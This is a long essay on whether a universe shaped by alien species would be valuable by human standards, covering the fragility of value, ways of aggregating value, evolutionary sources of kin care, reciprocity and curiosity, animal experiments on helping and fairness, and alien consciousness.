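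Anyone who claims that small differences in values lead to large losses has to explain how. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Joe Carlsmith says the closest thing to a formal argument that he has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law says that a measure that tracks a goal often stops tracking it once people optimise for the measure. Similarly, two sets of values may agree about familiar situations but disagree about the far larger space of possible universes that a superintelligence would search. The aliens' favourite universe might then be no better by human standards than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith notes that the argument still has to explain when and why the two sets of values would disagree.

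Strong optimisation cannot do the damage alone. Let H(x) be the value of universe x by human standards and A(x) its value by alien standards, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any possible universe. If a is the universe the aliens like best and h is the one humans like best, then

H(a) ≥ A(a) − ε ≥ A(h) − ε ≥ H(h) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the aliens like universe *a* at least as much as universe *h*. If ε is 0.05 and H(h) is 1, the aliens' favourite universe is worth at least 0.9 to humans, however powerful the aliens' superintelligence is.

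So a large loss requires a possible universe that humans and aliens value very differently. For example, a mind that gets bored and one that doesn't might agree about every life that anyone has ever lived, but disagree completely about a universe that repeats one perfect moment forever. The difference between their values is small in the sense that one sentence can describe it, but optimisation makes it matter, because the mind without boredom would build the repetitive universe.

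Katja Grace, whose objection Carlsmith reports, points out that Yudkowsky's three examples are quite specific sorts of "slightly different". Each removes a whole part of human value. Yudkowsky has elsewhere claimed more generally that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly. His three examples do not establish that. Aliens who minded repetition half as much as humans do would still get bored, and their universe might be somewhat repetitive without being worthless.

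Small differences in emphasis can still matter if a species doesn't value a mixture. Suppose aliens get 1.01 units of value from spending a given amount of energy on puzzles and 1.00 from spending it on friendship, and these amounts add up. They would then spend all their energy on puzzles. Humans who think each activity is worth little without the other would lose nearly all the value because of a 1% difference. Humans who were happy with either activity would lose hardly any.

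Carlsmith's main worry is that the extremal Goodhart argument also applies to differences between humans. Some of his friends think that a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or of people in experience machines, would be very good. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, a future shaped by those friends' values would be almost worthless by Carlsmith's standards, like a universe of paperclips. Carlsmith believes that many humans would do much better than paperclips by one another's standards. If so, a future can be valuable despite some differences in values, and the values of some aliens may be close enough too.

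### Babyeaters and Superhappies

In the science fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines human explorers who meet two alien species at once. Neither species is much like a paperclip maximiser.

The Babyeaters are crystalline, insect-like creatures who are logical and willing to discuss their differences with humans. They eat their own children, who are conscious and suffer, out of principle rather than hunger. A reader discussing *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part of the story, describes this practice as the whole basis of their moral action and cooperation. To a Babyeater, a galaxy of human parents who let all their children live would have no morality. The humans are just as horrified by the Babyeaters' future, because of the children's suffering.

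The Superhappies want to end suffering everywhere. They plan to change human minds so that people no longer feel pain, and to stop the Babyeaters from eating their children. They object to the human future because it would keep suffering that they could remove. Humans agree with them about the Babyeaters' children but do not want their own minds rebuilt. As the same reader remarks, it is hard to change one human characteristic without changing the whole person.

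By human standards, the Babyeaters' universe could be far worse than an empty one and the Superhappies' might be very good, although Yudkowsky's fragility argument might lead us to expect both to be worth about zero. The Babyeaters' universe might contain unimaginable numbers of children dying in pain, whereas a universe of paperclips would contain no victims. A contributor to *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fiction wiki All The Tropes, points out that the Superhappies have friends, create new things, make discoveries and enjoy meeting other species. They therefore have several of the things that Yudkowsky says a future of pure bliss would lack. A judge who cared only about happiness might put their universe above the human one.

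The story helps readers imagine intelligent species that understand one another perfectly well and still want incompatible futures. Readers can also use it to test their own standards, for instance by asking how much they would give up to avoid living as Superhappies. But it isn't evidence of how often evolution produces species like these. Yudkowsky says in his introduction to *Three Worlds Collide* that he wrote it to illustrate some points about metaethics and rational conduct, and he was free to choose aliens that suited his purpose.

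The story also doesn't show what either species' CEV would be, because its aliens have not finished reflecting on their values. The opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, describes a future in which AI never worked, so no species has a superintelligence that could extrapolate its wishes or rebuild the galaxies to suit them.

### Adding or multiplying

Two judges who agree about everything in an alien universe may still disagree about R if they combine its good and bad features differently. Suppose human value has ten components, and human CEV would realise all of them fully. Let c₁ to c₁₀ be the fraction of each that the alien universe realises. An additive judge takes the average:

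V = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀) / 10

A multiplicative judge takes the product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c₁₀

If the aliens realise every component to 50%, the additive judge values their universe at 0.5 and the multiplicative judge at about 0.001. At 90%, the values are 0.9 and about 0.35. Both judges value the human universe at 1, so these numbers are also their values of R. Much of the dispute about fragility is about which judge is right.

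Multiplying makes the whole universe worthless if any component is at zero, and it compounds small shortfalls in many components into a large one. Yudkowsky's boredom example supports only the first effect, and a judge could accept that effect without the second. A judge who used the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product, would agree with him about a universe without boredom but would give 0.5 to one where every component was at 50%.

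Alternatively, one component, perhaps consciousness, may be essential while the others add up. The value is then c₁ multiplied by the average of the other nine. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view, since he thinks losing some parts, but not others, would be disastrous, though he believes several are essential.

| What the alien universe contains | Average | Product | Geometric mean | One essential component × average of the rest |
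|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every component at 90% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Every component at 50% | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The essential component missing, the rest at 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One other component missing, the rest at 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) suggests that the value of the future may be roughly a product of many factors. In its toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

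The model is about human futures, but we can also apply it to alien species if we treat them as random draws by human standards. If human CEV scored 1 on every factor, R would be about 0.03, and the median species would have a value of about 0.009.

The evidence for multiplying the factors of value, rather than adding them, comes mostly from everyday life. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that wealth has roughly the distribution we would expect if it were a product of many factors. They also ask readers to imagine someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be much closer to the median than to the wellbeing of people with the best lives. This is a good reason to doubt simple addition and supports some compounding. But it doesn't show that a single failure brings the total near zero, since few people would say that everyone with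 chronic pain has a life worth almost nothing.

The product also depends on how finely the judge divides up human value. If ten components are each at 90%, the product is about 0.35. If the judge splits each into five smaller ones, also at 90%, the product falls to about 0.005, although nothing in the alien universe has changed. Unless there is a natural way to count components, there is little reason to take the exact numbers seriously.

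Both judges could also be partly right, because value might multiply within a community and add up across communities. A society with no freedom may be bad however happy it is, but that need not make a society in a distant galaxy any worse. Suppose the aliens realise all ten components to 50% in 99% of their galaxies and to 100% in the rest. The universe is then worth 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011, eleven times as much as if all the galaxies were at 50%. A species that let its members live in very different ways might therefore create much more value by human standards than one that imposed its favourite way of life everywhere.

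### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "near-best" if it is worth at least 90% as much as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 50% as much. They define these percentages using gambles involving extinction, just as R can be read as a probability.

They then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at any time live wonderfully happy lives. Those people can do almost anything that does not harm others, they have stopped fighting wars and destroying nature, and there is very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. Many people would expect this to be close to the best possible future. On many moral views, though, it loses most of the available value:

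- If total wellbeing matters, the common-sense utopia is far too small. A galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation confined to the solar system.
- If only conscious experience matters, people with rich and varied lives waste resources that could support minds in constant bliss. If knowledge, friendship and autonomy matter in themselves, a universe of those blissful minds would lose nearly everything.
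- If variety matters, a future of identical lives could lose most of its value even if each life was perfect. If it does not, any variety has a cost, because it means making some lives less good than the best kind.

No choice by humans or aliens about how to shape the universe is safe on every view. One alien species might want a few individuals who live for billions of years, and another might want huge numbers of short lives. Each universe would lose most of the available value on some reasonable view, so knowing that the aliens were kind and had interesting lives would not be enough to show that their universe kept most of that value.

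A future worth a small fraction of the best feasible one can still be wonderful. One participant in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one as barren or hollow. Our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might be worth no more than that. Yudkowsky, by contrast, pictures a dull universe that nobody would mourn. Two people could both put R at 0.00001 while one imagines a universe of near-worthless repetition and the other imagines happy aliens who could have been much happier.

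Unless human reflection sets the standard, human CEV might also miss a narrow target, so the target's narrowness alone does not make R small. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good human futures would tend to be if people made no more serious efforts than they do today to bring about the best outcome. They leave open whether people could hit the target if they tried, and CEV assumes considerable effort.

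### Does more of a good thing keep adding value?

A judge also has to decide whether the value of a universe has an upper limit. On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call an unbounded linear view, twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good. They estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

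A civilization that filled every galaxy could still miss most of the possible value, because some uses of energy and matter may be far more valuable than others. In one survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds unlike ours might be capable of much better experiences. If a few uses of resources are far better than the rest, someone who values outcomes linearly will want almost all resources devoted to those few.

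Let s be the share of available resources that a species uses for things the judge values, and e the average value the species gets per unit. On a linear view, R is (s × e for the aliens) / (s × e for humans). If both species settled everything but the aliens got a thousandth as much value per unit, R would be 0.001. If the aliens also left nine tenths of the galaxies untouched as a nature reserve, R would be 0.0001. Humans might want nature reserves too, which would raise R again.

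Many people think that value has diminishing returns instead. Suppose a universe with x common-sense utopias is worth x/(x + 1). One utopia is worth 0.5, and the total approaches 1 as the number grows. If human CEV would produce the equivalent of a billion utopias, its universe is worth almost 1. If aliens would produce the equivalent of only 100 by human standards, their universe is worth 100/101, so R is about 0.99, compared with 0.0000001 on a linear view. Diminishing returns can therefore make very different universes nearly equal in value. But if the aliens' universe lacks an essential component everywhere, x is 0 and so is R.

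This result also depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, including distant civilisations that we can never affect, it may make little practical difference. Let T be the value that already exists elsewhere, and let f be the function that gives diminishing returns. A civilisation that adds x raises the total by f(T + x) − f(T). When x is tiny compared with T, this is close to x multiplied by a constant, just as a short piece of a curve looks straight. The constant cancels when we divide the alien contribution by the human one, so R is nearly the same as on a linear view. Diminishing returns raise R substantially only if the judge applies them to the difference our civilisation makes, ignoring the value elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this way of judging has serious problems.

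Even then, R depends heavily on how the judge handles suffering and other bad things. Let G be the amount of good in a universe and B the amount of bad, both in units the size of a common-sense utopia, and let f(x) again be x/(x + 1). A judge could apply the limit to good and bad separately, so that the value is f(G) − f(B), or jointly, so that it is f(G − B) when there is more good than bad. Suppose an alien universe has a trillion units of good and ten units of bad, perhaps because of a cruel custom on a few worlds, while the human universe has as much good and no bad. R is then almost exactly 1 on the joint approach but only about 0.09 on the separate approach, because the alien universe is worth about 1 − 10/11 and the human universe about 1.

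If there is no limit to how much value bad things can subtract, R can be negative. Suppose each unit of bad subtracts 0.5, however many there are. The same alien universe would then be worth 1 − 5 = −4, much worse than an empty universe, even though it contains a hundred billion times as much good as bad. For a judge like this, whether a species would tolerate any cruelty at all could matter more than everything else it wanted.

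The joint approach makes good futures easiest to achieve, but it has strange implications. A future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of bad things that exactly cancel out would be no better than extinction. On the joint approach, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible and conclude that most plausible views make a near-best future a narrow target. Someone who finds the joint approach's result less troubling than the alternatives could reasonably think the target is wider and R is higher.

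A participant in a 2024 forum debate about AI systems thought that cosmopolitan, roughly utilitarian values are not fragile, although classical utilitarianism is a linear view and so might seem to make value especially fragile. The argument is that utilitarians want happy minds, which many kinds of civilisation would contain without having anything like the full range of human values. The participant was comfortable with large changes to humanity, such as genetic engineering or running human minds on computers, but worried more about an alien species arriving on Earth.

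The reply is consistent with Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument. A utilitarian might think that almost every civilisation would fall far short of the greatest possible happiness and still have little reason to prefer one species to another. Suppose ordinary happy lives produce a thousandth as much happiness per unit of energy as the best possible minds. A human universe and an alien universe, both full of such lives, would each be worth 0.001, and R would be 1. If human CEV instead devoted even a tenth of its resources to the best possible minds and alien CEV devoted none, the human universe would be worth about 0.1 and R would be about 0.01.

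## What evolved species are likely to value in common

Under Yudkowsky's fragility argument, a universe shaped by aliens could still be worth a great deal if evolution often produces the parts of human value that matter most. We have no aliens to study, but biologists know a lot about how natural selection shapes what animals want. The same process probably operates elsewhere, and Levin, Scott and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds in *Darwin's aliens* that alien life will undergo it.

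### How one goal becomes many desires

Natural selection favours inherited traits that lead to more surviving copies of the genes behind them. Biologists measure this success as inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's own offspring plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help. But animals don't want inclusive fitness, and no human had an explicit concept of it until the twentieth century.

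In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains why evolved animals value things other than reproductive success. No early brain could work out that eating fat in autumn would help its owner survive the winter and breed in spring, but an animal that found fat delicious would eat it anyway. Over millions of years animals acquired many such rewards, for eating, mating, building nests, helping siblings and making allies. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get those rewards. People today use contraception, eat sweets that harm them and listen to Bach. As Soares points out in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, people regularly trade reproductive success for other things they care about.

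Each reward is a proxy, something that went along with fitness in the ancestral environment. Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, give a well-documented example. Children of a brother and sister often inherit two copies of the same defective gene, so selection favoured people who avoided sex with siblings. Most societies knew nothing about the genetics, but children who live closely together during a sensitive period, from birth to about six, rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other later. Growing up together serves as a proxy for being siblings. The proxy misfires when unrelated children grow up together, as they did in Israeli kibbutzim and in Chinese families that adopted a girl as their son's future wife.

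An alien species whose larvae drifted apart at hatching would need some other proxy for kinship, such as smell, or might never meet its siblings and need none. Soares expects each species to have its own "shattering" of the fitness goal into proxies, because its body, brain and surroundings determined which ones worked. He thinks evolved minds will probably have more in common with one another than with AI systems trained by present methods. But he considers it possible that human and alien values hardly overlap, and also finds it plausible that they overlap a lot.

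Aliens would share a human value only if their ancestors faced the same evolutionary pressure as ours did and evolved the same kind of desire in response. The first condition is more likely to be met than the second.

### Care for kin

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. His rule is

rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene through recent common descent. For full siblings in a species like ours, r is 1/2. If helping her sister costs a woman one child and lets the sister raise three more, rB is 1.5, which is greater than 1, so genes for helping spread. For a first cousin r is 1/8, rB is 0.375, and they don't. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children.

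Relatedness concerns genes that vary within a population. Yudkowsky notes that humans share about 95% of their genes with chimpanzees, but a gene that everybody has cannot become more common. This overlap therefore does not lead selection to favour kindness to chimpanzees, or to strangers.

Hamilton's rule doesn't depend on DNA or on life on Earth. Wherever offspring inherit traits and relatives affect one another's chances of reproducing, selection can favour helping relatives, so care for kin is perhaps the safest guess about what aliens value. But the benefit to the relative, B, has to be large enough. A parent that releases a million eggs into an ocean current can do almost nothing for any one of them, and members of such a species might care intensely about choosing the right current while feeling nothing for their young. In a species that reproduces by cloning, relatedness, r, is 1,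 and individuals might die for one another as readily as skin cells die for the body.

Love of family also tends to be narrow. If a species cared only about relatives, its universe might contain many devoted families, which most humans would value, but no concern for anyone without a family to protect them.

### Reciprocity and fairness

Selection can also favour help between unrelated animals if the favour is likely enough to be returned. Suppose helping lowers an animal's fitness by c, receiving help raises it by b, and the recipient will return the favour with probability w. Selection favours helping when wb > c. If a meal adds three times as much to a starving animal's fitness as to a full one's, the full animal gains on average by sharing when the chance of return is above one in three. The animals have to meet repeatedly, and they need some way to stop helping those that never return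 the favour.

Species on other planets will surely face lean seasons and meet the same partners more than once, so selection for reciprocity should be common. Ruse and Wilson suggest that the emphasis some philosophers place on fairness and justice looks much like a product of reciprocity. Someone who takes too large a share of every joint project will eventually find nobody willing to work with them, and a person who feels that a fair split is right avoids this without having to calculate.

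Still, an animal can keep its bargains without caring about its partners. In *Niceness is unnatural*, an essay mainly about AI, Soares argues that human kindness, which leads us to partly adopt one another's goals, was useful because it made alliances easier, and that there are other ways to achieve this. A species might rely on reputations for honesty, or have minds so easy to read that nobody could hide a planned betrayal. Potential allies might even merge into one organism.

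Species that adopt others' goals could still differ greatly in the details. Soares asks how much of another's goals they would take on, how long their patience would last and which kinds of cheating would anger them. Aliens might, for example, forgive any theft but never forgive someone for breaking a silence.

### Curiosity and play

Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, expect aliens to search for things much as animals on Earth do. Food, water and mates usually come in patches, so a foraging animal must keep deciding whether to stay or move on. The best rule is to leave a patch once it yields less than the average rate across the whole environment, counting travel time. Animals approximate this with simple habits, such as leaving after a certain time without a find. In a computer game about fishing in a series of ponds, people used the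 same habit and did nearly as well as the ideal forager.

People also seem to search their memories the way animals forage for food. Those given three minutes to name animals would list several big cats, run out, and switch to pets or sea creatures. Todd and Miller think evolution reused the mechanisms for finding food, first for finding mates and then for finding ideas. Resources are probably patchy on any planet with life, so intelligent aliens may well explore ideas as humans do.

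That falls short of a love of learning. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would investigate something only when it expected the answer to be useful. Humans are drawn to problems with features that once tended to signal useful knowledge, even when they don't expect the answer to be useful. Another species would be drawn to different features, so it might find family trees fascinating and study physics only to build better ships.

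Play has a narrower evolutionary basis. Young mammals and some birds chase and wrestle while a parent feeds and guards them, so they can practise while mistakes do little harm. Young that hatch fully competent have little to practise. Any species that builds spacecraft must have a lot to learn, so its young probably go through a long apprenticeship, but they could spend it drilling anxiously and never do anything for fun.

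### Concern for strangers

Neither kin selection nor simple reciprocity explains why people send money to others on a different continent who will never learn their names. Soares suggests that human concern became this wide because of three conditions:

- **Sociality.** Our ancestors' success depended on people outside their families, so caring only about kin would have cost them allies.
- **Stupidity.** They could not calculate exactly what each kind act would earn them, so a general habit of kindness did better than case-by-case reckoning.
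- **Speed.** Selection did not have time to trim their concern back to the cases where it paid.

Nobody knows how often all three conditions hold. If each held for half of all intelligent species, independently of the others, one species in eight would meet them all. But a species that has built a civilisation is probably more likely than other intelligent species to meet two of them. It almost certainly needed cooperation beyond the family, unless its families were enormous. It may also have been a poor calculator, because a species can start building as soon as it is clever enough, and will then transform its world long before it evolves to be much cleverer. If the probabilities are 0.9 for sociality, 0.7 for poor calculation and 0.5 for speed, the share rises to about 0.3. These numbers are also guesses.

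The speed condition depends partly on generation length. Humans went from the first farms to spacecraft in about 10,000 years, or 400 generations of 25 years. A species with one-year generations that made technical progress at the same pace would go through 10,000 generations, so selection would have 25 times as many generations in which to remove kindness that didn't help its bearers reproduce.

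A species' attitude to outsiders also depends on which outsiders it evolved among. Early humans competed with other human bands, who were also possible trading partners and mates. In Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species that becomes intelligent through a long conflict with a rival species, each preying on the other. Its members might be "obligate xenophobes" who would think peace with aliens insane. They could be loyal and generous to each other and still want every other mind in their galaxies dead.

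Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly.

### What animal experiments show about motives

Biologists have found helping, sharing and punishment in many species. Whether this is evidence of shared values depends on what the animals want when they behave this way.

Vampire bats die after two or three nights without blood, and a bat that has fed often regurgitates some for one that has not. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson investigated who feeds whom in *Food Sharing in Vampire Bats* (2013). Over two years, they repeatedly withheld food from one of 20 captive bats, then returned the hungry bat to its fed companions. They observed sharing on 48 days. The amount a bat had received from a partner was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave that partner.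 Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats ignored kinship. Donors started the sharing more often than recipients did, so pestering by hungry bats does not explain it.

This is good evidence that reciprocity can evolve in an animal with a small brain, but it doesn't show that bats keep track of what others owe them. Bats that shared food also groomed one another, and a simpler explanation is that a bat becomes attached to particular companions and feeds the ones it likes. Attachment would then be a proxy that evolved because it led to repayment. A species that extrapolated such a motive might want a universe full of close friendships, though nothing in the experiment suggests that bats care about those outside their roost.

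Rats come closer to rescuing someone in distress. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with its cage-mate, which was trapped in a narrow tube that opened only from the outside. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions without a trapped rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, rats typically opened both tubes and let the freed cage-mate have some.

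The free rat may have felt something like sympathy, but Alan Silberberg and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment in 2014 and argued that a desire for social contact could explain the behaviour. In a follow-up the same year, Bartal's team found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of a strain they had never lived with. White rats raised with a black-and-white strain freed black-and-white strangers and left white ones in the tube. Rats can therefore come to help other strains, but only through experience with them. They apparently respond to what is familiar, which in the wild would usually be their own kin or colony.

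The evidence for a sense of fairness in animals is much weaker than its fame suggests. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported in *Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (2003) that five female capuchin monkeys nearly always traded a token for a slice of cucumber if their neighbour got cucumber too. When the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, they often refused to trade or threw the cucumber away. They did so about 80% of the time when the neighbour got the grape without trading anything for it.

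Other researchers then struggled to repeat the result. A monkey might refuse cucumber because it can see a grape and hopes for one, whether or not another monkey gets it. Jan Engelmann and colleagues found in 2017 that chimpanzees turned down poor food more often when a human handed it out than when a machine did, which suggests they were disappointed in the human more than they were comparing themselves with another chimpanzee. A 2024 meta-analysis by Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled more than 60,000 observations of 18 species in tests of this kind and found no evidence that animals object to getting less than others. If ordinary social life among clever animals isn't enough to produce a sense of fairness, we should be less confident that it is common among aliens. It could still be common among those that build civilisations, if large-scale trade or joint projects produce it.

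Honeybees cooperate on a far larger scale than any of these mammals, partly because workers enforce it. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that become males. In *Worker Policing in the Honeybee* (1989), Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher put male eggs laid by workers and by the queen into colonies and found that workers soon removed nearly all the workers' eggs but spared many of the queen's.

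Hamilton's rule explains why workers destroy one another's eggs. A worker shares 50% of her genes with her own son and 25% with a son of the queen. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker shares on average 30% with another worker and only 15% with that worker's son. Each worker would therefore do best to lay her own eggs, but she does better if the queen's sons are raised than if other workers' sons are. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in 2006 and found that fewer workers tried to lay where this policing was more effective. Much of the apparent selflessness in an insect colony depends on workers having little to gain from selfishness.

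### Would building a civilisation make species alike?

Most intelligent species may never leave their planets. The case for expecting familiar values among those that do rests largely on what it takes to leave.

To develop metallurgy, calculus and rocketry, a species needs large numbers of individuals who specialise, exchange what they make and learn from others besides their ancestors. Each generation also has to build on what the last one knew instead of rediscovering it, which requires teachers willing to teach and pupils able to trust them. This makes reciprocity, honesty and some respect for knowledge more likely among spacefaring species than among animals generally.

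The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum defends a broader version of this view in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*. The bookseller NHBS quotes him calling movement, communication and cooperation "solutions to universal problems". Kershenbaum studies wolves and dolphins, which make similar whistling sounds even though they are only distantly related and live in very different places. Garget's University of Cambridge feature about the book, also titled *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, reports his explanation that such sounds are the best way to send information over long distances. Aliens that need to do the same might whistle too. But species can use similar whistles to send very different messages, and similar forms of cooperation to pursue very different ends.

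Todd and Miller think intelligent aliens will probably descend from social animals that reproduced sexually and chose their mates carefully. A complex brain depends on many genes, so harmful mutations are likely to affect how well it works. Wit, language and art can therefore advertise good genes, as a peacock's tail does, and mates who prefer these traits can drive the evolution of greater intelligence. If Miller's account of human evolution is right and applies elsewhere, aliens may care about creativity and beauty for much the same reason humans do. They would probably also feel disgust, because parasites are a problem for all complex life, and they might extend it to bad behaviour and bad ideas.

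Earth's history is only weak evidence for any particular route to technological civilisation. Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II* points out that one lineage among millions has produced such a civilisation in the 600 million years since complex life appeared, and treats this as a sign that the path was quirky. A hard path might make all the species that complete it alike. Or there might be many hard paths, each requiring different luck, and humans happened to take one.

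Intelligence could also evolve in a hive species. Levin and colleagues argue that complex life arises when separate individuals join into a larger one, as cells did in forming animals. The parts have to share the same interests, so they don't need kindness between them. If a colony of close relatives became intelligent, its members could specialise and share knowledge without ever trusting a stranger, and fairness between individuals might mean nothing to them. Hives might still trade with each other and learn to keep their bargains, so reciprocity could develop between hives.

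The filter favours cooperation, whatever its motive. Suppose that of 100 intelligent species, 10 cooperate because they care about unrelated companions, 10 live in hives and 80 are mostly solitary. If a species in either of the first two groups has a 20% chance of building a civilisation and a solitary species has a 1% chance, then on average 2 caring species, 2 hive species and 0.8 solitary species succeed. Caring species rise from 10% of all intelligent species to about 42% of those that build civilisations, and so do hive species. The caring share would be higher if hives were bad at inventing things, perhaps because their members all thought alike.

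The filter could also make several human values tend to occur together. The earlier estimate that only one species in 1,024 would have all ten essential parts assumed that each part had an independent 50% chance of occurring. If living in groups, choosing mates for their minds and raising young slowly tended to produce all ten together, nearly half of species might have the full set. If those species' universes were half as good as the human one, R would be about 0.25 instead of 0.0005. Biologists do not yet know how closely these traits go together outside Earth's history, and this uncertainty alone could change R by a factor of several hundred.

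The philosopher Erik Wielenberg thinks a long childhood was important to human morality. IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* reports that human children need care for so long that parents had to form lasting bonds and rely on other adults for help. Wielenberg argues that a moralising species like ours would have to evolve quite differently from lions or bonobos. He finds social insects so different from us that it is hard to tell whether they could become moral at all. This is also a problem for Street's suggestion about what we would value if we had evolved like them.

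Ruse and Wilson, by contrast, find it easy to imagine intelligent aliens who sincerely approve of cannibalism, incest, killing their parents and eating one another's faeces. Some animals already do such things, and humans might too if they had evolved from different ancestors. They argue that this is possible because moral feelings come from "epigenetic rules", inherited biases in how a mind develops. An experiment on colour words shows how such a bias can make cultures agree. Volunteers from the Dani people of New Guinea, whose language had very few colour terms, learned new ones about twice as fast when the words matched the four basic hues that speakers of 20 other languages pick out. Ruse and Wilson think morality works similarly, so that human cultures tend to converge on an ethic, while a species with different biases would have a radically different one.

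Their argument is a reason to expect two humans to have more similar values after reflection than a human and an alien. But, as with Darwin's imagined hive-dwellers, how much the aliens' values differ from ours depends on why they have such customs. Aliens who ate their dead parents out of love might be closer to us than aliens who buried theirs properly but felt nothing.

The historian of science Robert Richards rejects their conclusion altogether. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* (2019), he agrees that evolution produced morality, but holds that moral judgements are still objective and that nobody can coherently conceive of a fundamentally different moral system. Even if he is right, a species that knew it was wrong to exterminate its neighbours might still want to.

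### One tree of life

All the evidence comes from a single planet where every known organism descends from a common ancestor. Bats, rats, monkeys and humans are all mammals, and their ancestors were nursing their young long before any of these species existed. Similar feelings in all four might therefore be closer to one observation than four. Bees are much more distant relatives, and their societies, the largest in these experiments, rely heavily on kinship and policing. If we count independent origins instead of species, human-style concern looks less typical.

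Another difficulty is that evolutionary theory predicts what aliens feel before they reflect. Todd and Miller limit their predictions to naturally evolved minds, before a species starts to redesign itself or build AI. But a species' extrapolated volition is what it would want after thinking through those possibilities.

Reflection can magnify small differences. Soares describes a person who loves sneering at outsiders but feels a slight doubt about it, and who eventually gives it up even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. Suppose two species both feel strong concern for anyone they see suffering and none for those out of sight. Members of the first notice the inconsistency and decide that distance should not matter. Members of the second also notice it, but they conclude that their concern was only a way to win allies, and they remove the concern from their minds. A biologist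 who studied both species before they reflected might have found no difference between them.

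## Consciousness and suffering in a universe run by aliens

An alien species could trade, keep its promises and build starships without feeling anything. If evolution often produces species like that, many universes run by aliens would contain no joy or misery. How much this lowers R depends on what the judge thinks makes a universe good.

### How much experience adds to R

Let q be the probability that the alien universe would be full of conscious experience. Let v be its expected value if it is, and u its expected value if it isn't, with the human universe worth 1. Then

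R = qv + (1 − q)u

Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so for them u is 0 and R is proportional to q. If people also value knowledge, friendship or beauty, and think some of these are worth something even when nobody feels anything, u is above 0 and q matters less. It matters least to people who value complexity, culture or satisfied preferences for their own sake, because they might care about unfeeling aliens almost as much as conscious ones. In this example, v is 0.5 for all three judges.

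| What the judge values | u | R if q = 0.3 | R if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and the absence of pain | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Several goods, some of which need no experience | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Complexity, culture or satisfied preferences in themselves | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Someone can value many things and still agree with the hedonist about u. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks discoveries nobody experienced would be worth little. A person who cares about satisfied preferences may think only felt desires count.

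In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober report that some philosophers regard consciousness as the most valuable thing in the universe and the basis of moral status, while others, such as Neil Levy and David Papineau, are more sceptical. Schwitzgebel and Pober also discuss an idea they trace to Geoffrey Lee, that each alien species might have its own inner property that gives its members' lives as much meaning as consciousness gives ours. If so, a hedonist who assigned no value to a universe of such aliens because it contained no pleasure might be missing something just as good.

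Soares finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures to an empty one even if none of them felt anything. Crystal formations with a strange culture and a long history might still be fascinating to talk to. But he would be much more confident that an alien universe was better than an empty one if the aliens could experience it.

### Why a clever species might feel nothing

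In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares puts the odds that many rather than few advanced alien species are sentient at 1:2 or 1:3, a probability of 33% or 25%. These odds assume that he has made no huge mistake in his understanding of minds, and he thinks there is about a one-in-four chance that he has. He doesn't know what to expect if so, which means the overall probability could be anywhere from 19% (0.75 × 0.25) to 50% (0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25).

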